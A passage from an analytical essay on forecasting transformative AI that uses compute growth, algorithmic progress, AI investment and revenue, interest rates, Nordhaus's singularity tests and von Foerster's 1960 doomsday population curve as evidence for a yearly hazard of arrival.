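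This assumes every doubling of compute is equally likely to produce AGI, whether it starts from 10^20 operations or 10^26. The assumption is reasonable if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as it roughly does in the data Ho and colleagues used. Fast growth also makes failures accumulate faster. Ten years of fivefold annual growth add 1,620 failures, which lower the chance per trial to 1 in 6,620 and the yearly hazard to 2.4%. If compute grows at a constant rate, even a high one, the estimated hazard slowly falls, and it can rise only if growth speeds up.

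Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 15% when he defined trials by compute, 4% when he defined them by calendar years, and 8% when he defined each trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers. He gave each version a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can never exist a weight of 10%, which gave an overall estimate of 8%.

### The objection that "the first trial" has no meaning

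If a trial is a 1% increase in computing power, nobody could have built AGI in the first trial after 1956. There is also no reason to choose 1% over 2%, or a year over a month. These choices change the answer under Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research if a trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson agrees that no definition has special status, but argues that forecasters should set the first-trial probability, p₁, by judging the chance of success over a longer period. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With v = 1, this requires p₁ = 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3,120 with monthly trials, both 3.8%. When p₁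 is set this way, the length of a trial does not affect the forecast.

The reply works for different-sized units of the same input, but it doesn't help in choosing between inputs, because a year and a 1% rise in compute are not fixed multiples of each other. The formula can't determine whether time or compute drives progress. The jump from 1.5-fold to fivefold growth in compute leaves the hazard unchanged if time drives progress and quadruples it if compute does.

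Another objection is that the chance per trial is unlikely to be constant. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In these models, the chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, they gave chances within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because they did not fix the number of remaining steps.

The more serious weakness is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how good AI already is. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Now that models can complete tasks that take people a week, the omission probably makes the estimates too low. The method is still useful for comparing periods with different rates of compute growth.

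### How fast the largest training runs have grown

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made the first widely cited estimate of the growth in training compute. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period. A 2019 addendum showed that compute had grown at about the Moore's law pace before 2012.

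The trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months ended around the time OpenAI published it. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold over those months, but GPT-3 used at most about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of large-scale models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time. This group's compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

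In its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), or about 10,000-fold in total among the top five models. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run.

The table converts each estimate into trials, again with a 1 in 5,000 chance for each.

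| Estimate | Growth a year | Trials a year | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, before 2010 | 1.52× | 42 | 0.8% |
| *AI and Compute*, 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 246 | 4.8% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022 | 4× | 139 | 2.7% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models from 2015 | 2.3× | 84 | 1.7% |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5× | 162 | 3.2% |

### How much the breaks depend on which models count

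The break around 2010 appears in every version. Training compute has grown at least 2.3-fold a year since then, compared with about 1.5-fold before, so the model implies a yearly chance two to four times as high if the chance per trial is the same. The later breaks are much less certain.

AlphaGo Zero shows why. It learned by playing millions of games against itself and used far more compute than most systems of its time, so a trend line is very steep if it ends with AlphaGo Zero and very flat if it starts there. Davidson's definition counts only the largest run so far, so it gives fewer than 30 trials a year between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Taken literally, this means the yearly chance of AGI fell from 4.8% to about 0.5% after 2017 and then recovered. It is hard to believe that the chance fell that much just because no run used much more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

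AlphaGo Zero also affects estimates of the current trend. Record training compute rose about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but only 2.5- to 3-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Whether growth sped up in 2020 depends on whether a Go program belongs in the same series as language models. There is good reason to leave it out, since companies now focus mostly on language models. But starting a series after a slow period also makes growth look faster.

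Analysts also have to choose which stages of training to count. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that growth in pretraining paused because companies ran out of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend and use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. An analyst could report a slowdown in 2025 by counting only pretraining, but might see steady growth after adding reinforcement learning.

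Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, so many of the recent points on these charts are outsiders' estimates.

### Anthropic's models under 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer released information suggesting that some of those estimates were much too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that compute had tracked the frontier less closely than people expected and that some of the models had used far less than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

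*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess that training Claude Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations, roughly what Epoch AI's trend predicts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations would be at least 17 months behind that trend.

However, the statement covers only "most" models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, noted that the statement includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic was not leaving out a large part of training. But a commenter there pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, and has now cut that estimate to about a quarter.

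An earlier statement supports this. On his blog, Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. At fivefold yearly growth, compute would have increased about 17 times over the next 21 months. Most of Anthropic's models were still under 10^26, so the training compute of the typical Claude model has probably grown more slowly than the industry trend.

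### How large the algorithmic gains are

Ho and colleagues provide an outside estimate of algorithmic progress, measured by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given capability. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.
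2. For each frontier model, they subtracted the capability that its compute would explain. The remainder, which they attribute to algorithms, rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They converted that gain into an equivalent saving of compute: e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

Fivefold yearly growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, so algorithms and compute have contributed about equally to progress. That does not support Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated, but the estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly saving in compute from better algorithms, which would mean algorithms account for 46% of progress. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold saving, which would raise that share to 65%. The full range of estimates runs from no saving to a fiftyfold one.

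Other estimates vary just as much because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and gives its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The newer figure measures how much less compute any developer needs to match a capability after another developer has reached it. If the first model to reach it used far more compute than necessary, the reduction looks very large even though the frontier hasn't moved. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of overall progress.

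Kaplan could be right, and so could Ho and colleagues, who measured many companies up to 2025. If Anthropic kept its runs small while its models improved quickly, nearly all of its gains must have come from something other than run size. Anthropic knows its own compute but not its competitors', so its statement is strong evidence about Claude but weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

Developing better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can therefore need a lot of compute even if its training runs are small, so the size of one run is a poor measure of the total.

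### What compute alone can still show

The size of the largest training run is now a poor indicator of whether the yearly chance has risen. Benchmark progress sped up in 2024 without a matching change in Epoch AI's compute trend, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. If better algorithms doubled the yearly chance, training compute could keep growing as if nothing had changed. Steady compute growth would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate.

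The absolute size of a training run is no better as a warning sign. A forecaster who watched only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed several Claude models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now suggests that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, according to IT之家.

A forecaster can fix Davidson's method by counting each 1% increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as a trial. With fivefold growth in compute and sixfold gains in efficiency, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, which gives 342 trials. Compute growth accounts for a little under half of them, so a change in its rate would still noticeably affect the yearly chance.

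This calculation treats compute and algorithmic progress as independent, although some algorithms only help at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If compute stopped growing, developers would gain less from methods like this. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of their runs doesn't change much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this.

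### Why the yearly chance may peak and then fall

Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is slower than the fivefold growth in training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023, by roughly sixfold according to Epoch AI, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate.

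AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a company had 12.5% and increased its compute fivefold a year while the world's supply grew 3.3-fold. It would have half of all AI compute by the spring of 2029 and all of it by the end of 2030. If supply grew only 2.5-fold a year, the company would have all of it by the end of 2028. Several companies cannot all expand their shares this quickly, so their compute growth has to slow before then, even if investors would pay for more.

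Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, yearly compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

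In Davidson's model, slower growth in training compute means fewer trials a year and so a lower yearly chance of AGI. The chance per trial also keeps falling as failures accumulate. If AGI does not arrive while compute is growing quickly, the yearly chance peaks and then declines, possibly for decades. If growth returned to 1.5-fold a year and compute were all that mattered, the yearly chance would drop by three quarters, to about its level before 2010.

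How far it would fall depends on algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this would slow too, because in their model spending on compute also produces better algorithms. METR's time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon. Their model assumes there is no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more compute.

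McCandlish expects the opposite. He thinks progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow, as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms. The table shows how much the disagreement matters if compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute growth | Trials a year | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
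| No slowdown in compute, for comparison | 6× | 30× | 342 | none |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.6× | 2.4× | 86 | −75% |
| Continues at its old pace | 6× | 9× | 221 | −35% |
| Becomes twice as fast | 36× | 54× | 401 | +17% |

Recent evidence counts against strict proportionality. Time horizons began doubling faster in 2024, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing at about the same rate. But chip sales surged in 2023, so researchers may have gained a lot of computing power for experiments, which is not included in the compute of the largest runs. If that sped up progress, a slowdown in chip production would probably slow it again.

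A 75% fall in the yearly chance therefore looks like the pessimistic end of the range. The chance will probably fall moderately if AI's contribution to research stays modest, and it could keep rising if AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Since chip production limits the growth of both training runs and experiments, quarterly chip sales should give earlier warning of a peak than the size of the largest model.

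## Investment, revenue and interest rates as evidence

Companies commit money to chips and data centres months or years before they train a model on them, so spending plans can give even earlier warning than chip sales. Higher spending can directly raise the yearly chance of transformative AI because it buys the computing power that makes progress possible. It also reflects what managers and investors believe, but beliefs can follow fashion. A company that doubles its spending to match its rivals buys just as many chips as one that has studied the question, but its decision is weaker evidence that AI is about to transform the economy.

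### Capital spending

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used company filings to add up the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Total, $ billion | Growth | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 0.8% |
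| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 44% | 3.4% |

Spending plans for 2026 have grown since the Wachters collected forecasts in the spring. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put the same four companies' 2025 total at about $410 billion. The Wachters give a lower figure of $360 billion, partly because they use Microsoft's financial year, which ended in June 2025.

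Spending growth seems to speed up in 2024. An analyst could check this with a Chow test on the logarithms of the five yearly totals from 2022 to 2026, fitting one line to 2022 and 2023 and another to the later years. F is then about 20. In a long series, that would be very strong evidence of a break, but fitting four coefficients to five points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so an F that large would arise 16% of the time by chance. The true false-alarm rate is higher, because the analyst picked 2024 after seeing the totals. Quarterly accounts would give a longer series. Hardly anyone doubts that spending surged, but it is much less clear how far the surge should move an estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI.

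### Booms that came before

US investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, a level that AI spending passed in 2026. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. The Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology shares, closed at 5,048 in March 2000 and at 1,114 in October 2002. The internet changed the economy, but a forecaster who took the spending as a sign that growth was about to rise sharply would have been wrong.

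A bubble can still raise the yearly chance of transformative AI, because data centres remain useful even if investors were wrong to pay for them. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders but left the country with much of its rail network. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which temporary optimism raises share prices, which funds construction. In this model, if investors lose confidence before the stock of capital passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to where it started. If they lose confidence later, share prices fall but the capacity remains.

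The Wachters worked out what the five companies must believe if their spending is rational:

1. Before the boom the companies spent $155 billion a year. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion.
2. They will spend about $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.
3. For this not to lose money, the productivity of the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold.

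A 2.7-fold rise in one small sector would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030. Two further booms of the same size would add 58%, but the companies' spending up to 2027 makes sense without them. Managers could therefore spend this much without expecting transformative AI. The companies are also competing for the same markets, and each may invest as if it will win, so together they may build too much.

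Suppose a surge like this would occur in 90% of cases if the yearly chance of transformative AI had risen, and in 40% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, which would raise a 20% belief in a rise to 36%.

### Revenue

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark because customers pay for AI only if they expect it to be useful. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of about eightfold a year in early 2026.

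Todd points out that this apparent acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold, although neither company's growth has sped up.

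Todd's test was whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had the larger share of the market, or slow to OpenAI's rate. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. But Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Sustained for a year, those rates would mean 4.7-fold and 35-fold growth, so the latest is much closer to OpenAI's. A shortage of computing power may have held sales back, since Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue data corrected for the mix of companies therefore show no clear upward break, and the most recent change is a slowdown.

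### Share prices

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Also on 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

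Share prices have no fixed relationship to the yearly chance of transformative AI. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices. A share index can therefore fall because investors expect less from AI or because they fear it more.

The Wachters nevertheless derive a yearly chance from share prices. In May 2026 dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1% of the share price. They assume that investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation: 2.7% from safe 30-year bonds plus 5% for the risk of holding shares. The remaining 7% must come from dividend growth. If that growth comes from AI booms that each raise productivity 2.7-fold, the chance of a boom must be about 4% a year, because a 4% chance of a 170% rise gives average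 growth of roughly 7%.

The result is a hazard rate for another boom in the AI sector, which would require much less than transformative AI. The estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions than to share prices. If all share prices fell by 12%, it would drop by less than 0.1 percentage points. If investors required a risk premium of 4% instead of 5%, it would drop by 0.6 points.

### The interest-rate argument

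Interest rates have a clearer theoretical link to transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue as follows:

1. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are rich than when they are poor.
2. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
3. People who expect AI to kill them soon also have less reason to save.
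4. In both cases there are fewer savings to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.

The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

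The same reasoning converts a hazard into an interest rate. Suppose that consumption grows 1% a year until transformative AI arrives and 30% a year afterwards, and that investors know the yearly chance of arrival. With the same values of ρ and σ, a safe 30-year bond would pay:

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
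| 10% | 11.0% |

If arrival meant extinction, a 5% chance would give 7.1%.

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. If the rate would have been 2% without AI, the extra 0.75 points would correspond to a yearly chance of transformative AI of a little under 1%, far below the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI, and if it were also 2.75%, investors would be giving transformative AI no chance.

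In the January 2023 post that first made the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. A low interest rate cannot show which is true, but it can show that investors do not expect 30% growth soon. Halperin calls the argument a "simple gut check" on that extreme case. He thinks it would be hard to use interest rates to detect a rise in growth from 2% or 3% to 5%.

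### Evidence and objections

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be higher. They found a similar link in professional forecasts for 89 countries. The growth periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they appear to, and none of these economies grew at close to 30% a year.

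Uncertainty weakens the argument. If growth is uncertain, the formula becomes:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. People who fear that AI could leave them poorer save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. With σ = 1, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth leaves the interest rate unchanged if the standard deviation of growth rises from 2 to about 14.3 percentage points at the same time.

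The Wachters find the same effect in a model where each year has a 4% chance of a large boom. When AI makes up the whole economy and investors are moderately risk-averse, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by three percentage points. On this view, investors could expect very fast growth without safe rates moving much.

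Other objections concern what growth would do for people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues concede that rates might not rise if AI created new goods that kept extra money as valuable to people as before, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

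The most awkward evidence is that long-term rates fall when good news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this was not chance, they compared the results with those for random dates in the same years. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

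In a standard model, the average fall in interest rates means that each release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of them, which would push rates down. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make the US government's debt easier to repay, so investors accept a lower return on it. Under either explanation, investors could become more optimistic about AI while rates fall.

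There is little reason to think AI caused the recent break in real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed, fell for decades and have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They cite another team's finding that the rise is statistically significant. But it began more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Christensen and Rudebusch also added up the changes in the natural rate over the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it.

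A modest rise or fall in interest rates therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A rise of several percentage points that inflation and government borrowing could not explain would be strong evidence that investors had changed their minds. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher level than today's.

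### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs in the economy that growth is about to accelerate without limit as computers take over production. The outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace labour and other inputs. If it replaces them easily, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth keeps rising because machines produce more machines. Otherwise, the scarce inputs hold growth back however cheap computing becomes. In a simulation with easy replacement and technology improving 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

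The 2015 working paper turns this into six tests on US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates some of them every month and adds others, such as real interest rates and electricity generation.

| Series | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found in 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | No: a slight decline since 1949 | Neutral |
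| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Yes: about half a point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | It falls faster and faster | No: the fall slowed after 2000 | Not included |
| Capital relative to output | It rises rapidly | No: it fell slowly | Left out, because the direction is unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital | It rises towards 100% | Yes, but slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
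| Wage growth | It speeds up | No: 1.1% a year after 2000, down from 2.0% in the 1990s | Not included |

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology was making cheaper, and found that they were not. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his simulation happens once capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the trend in capital's share in a straight line gave a date around 2100. Because the process is supposed to accelerate, that date is less informative than the failed tests.

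Stanford researchers fit a trend to each of 12 indicators using data up to 2019, simulate how each would vary around its 2010 level, and compare the simulations with recent data. They count a value above the 80th percentile of the simulations as mild evidence of transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. Six indicators are neutral, four show mild evidence and two show strong evidence, and the researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

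Neither of the two strong results is a trend break. The simulations stay at the 2010 level, so a series that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising will eventually pass the threshold. Stanford describes both capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets as continuing their historical upward trends. This is evidence that the economy is moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but it was already doing so before ChatGPT was released.

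### Effects on output so far

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that productivity was taking off. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that productivity growth was 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% in earlier years. But by July his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth, and The Overshoot judged growth to be only slightly above its long-term trend. Productivity growth data are noisy, so one good year is weak evidence of a takeoff.

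AI can also raise output before it makes anyone more productive. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, describes two ways: companies spend money on data centres, and people whose shares have gone up spend more. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, he puts the total gain at about 0.6%. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

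The Wachters estimate that British output per head grew 1.7-fold between 1760 and 1840, or about 0.7% a year. AI's whole effect on American output so far therefore equals about one year of growth during the first industrial revolution. Output figures can also be slow to show a major economic change. Growth of 0.7% a year is smaller than the normal ups and downs of a modern economy, so an economist watching yearly GDP would have taken decades to notice the industrial revolution.

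### Which signals come first

Share prices mostly reflect public discussion of AI. In February 2026 an essay that imagined AI wiping out white-collar work went viral, and the host of the Mercatus interview recalls that shares fell at about the same time, which some people blamed on the essay. A sell-off matters more for its effect on investment, since companies that cannot raise money cheaply will build fewer data centres. Long-term interest rates should move before transformative AI arrives if investors expect it, but for now they are useful only for detecting very large changes in belief.

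Output, productivity and capital's share of income lag behind AI capability. AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies long before it changed national accounts, so waiting for Nordhaus's tests to turn positive would mean losing most of the warning time. Revenue also lags behind capability, but by less, because customers start paying soon after a model becomes useful.

Contracts for future computing capacity give the most notice. Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates running into 2031. These commitments indicate how much computing power the company will have if it keeps to its plans, but not whether it has good reasons to want it.

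The price of renting chips could show whether AI work is becoming more valuable. Todd reasons that if AI could do the work of an office employee, companies would bid up the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip from about $2 an hour towards an employee's wage, perhaps $50. The price has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months to spring 2026, leaving it about 46% above its old trend.

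Shortages can also raise prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI has already pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Four months of higher rents could therefore result from a shortage alone. If rents kept rising for a year or more while manufacturers delivered many more chips, a shortage would be a much less likely explanation.

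## How trend lines have been misused in both directions

Forecasters can derive a date for transformative AI from benchmark scores or chip orders only by extending a trend line past the last data point. Some have followed a well-fitting curve to an absurd conclusion, and others have wrongly assumed that a steep trend must soon flatten.

### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in Science called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years:

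N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years and N is the number of people. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the predicted population grows to infinity. The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

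Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the formula by arguing that people cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. Animals usually compete more as they multiply, so their growth slows.

In the middle of 1960 there were 66.37 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 63.6, and dividing 179 billion by 63.6 gives 2.81 billion. The real population was about 3 billion, so the formula's estimate was 6% too low. The table repeats the calculation for the years in which the population reached the round numbers in Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

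| Year | Formula, billion | Actual, billion | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 | 23% |

For just over thirty years after publication, world population was slightly above the curve. *Stuart Umpleby's Website* lists a 1975 paper in Science called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and a 1987 paper by Umpleby, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993, about when the curve rose above the real population.

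The population growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. According to Our World in Data, the rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023. The formula required it to keep rising and, from 1984, to exceed 2.3%, which was faster than the world's population had ever grown. By then the actual rate had been below its peak for two decades. Someone who checked only the population level in 1987 would have found a 6% error and considered the forecast successful.

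Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children. The formula has no term for that choice, although the 1960 paper ended by discussing how society might hold families to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limit to take effect. If so, he knew that the curve had to fail but could not use it to predict when.

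Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data up to 2023 and found that a hyperbola fits well only from about 1700 to 2000, with an end date of 2030. Growth before 1700 followed a slower curve. He then proposed a replacement that fits three centuries of data closely, bends before the end date and peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. His own data give 8.06 billion for the middle of 2023, and Our World in Data puts the yearly increase at 69 million people, so the population has probably passed his peak already, and the new curve seems to have failed within about three years.

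### Why a hyperbola must have an end date

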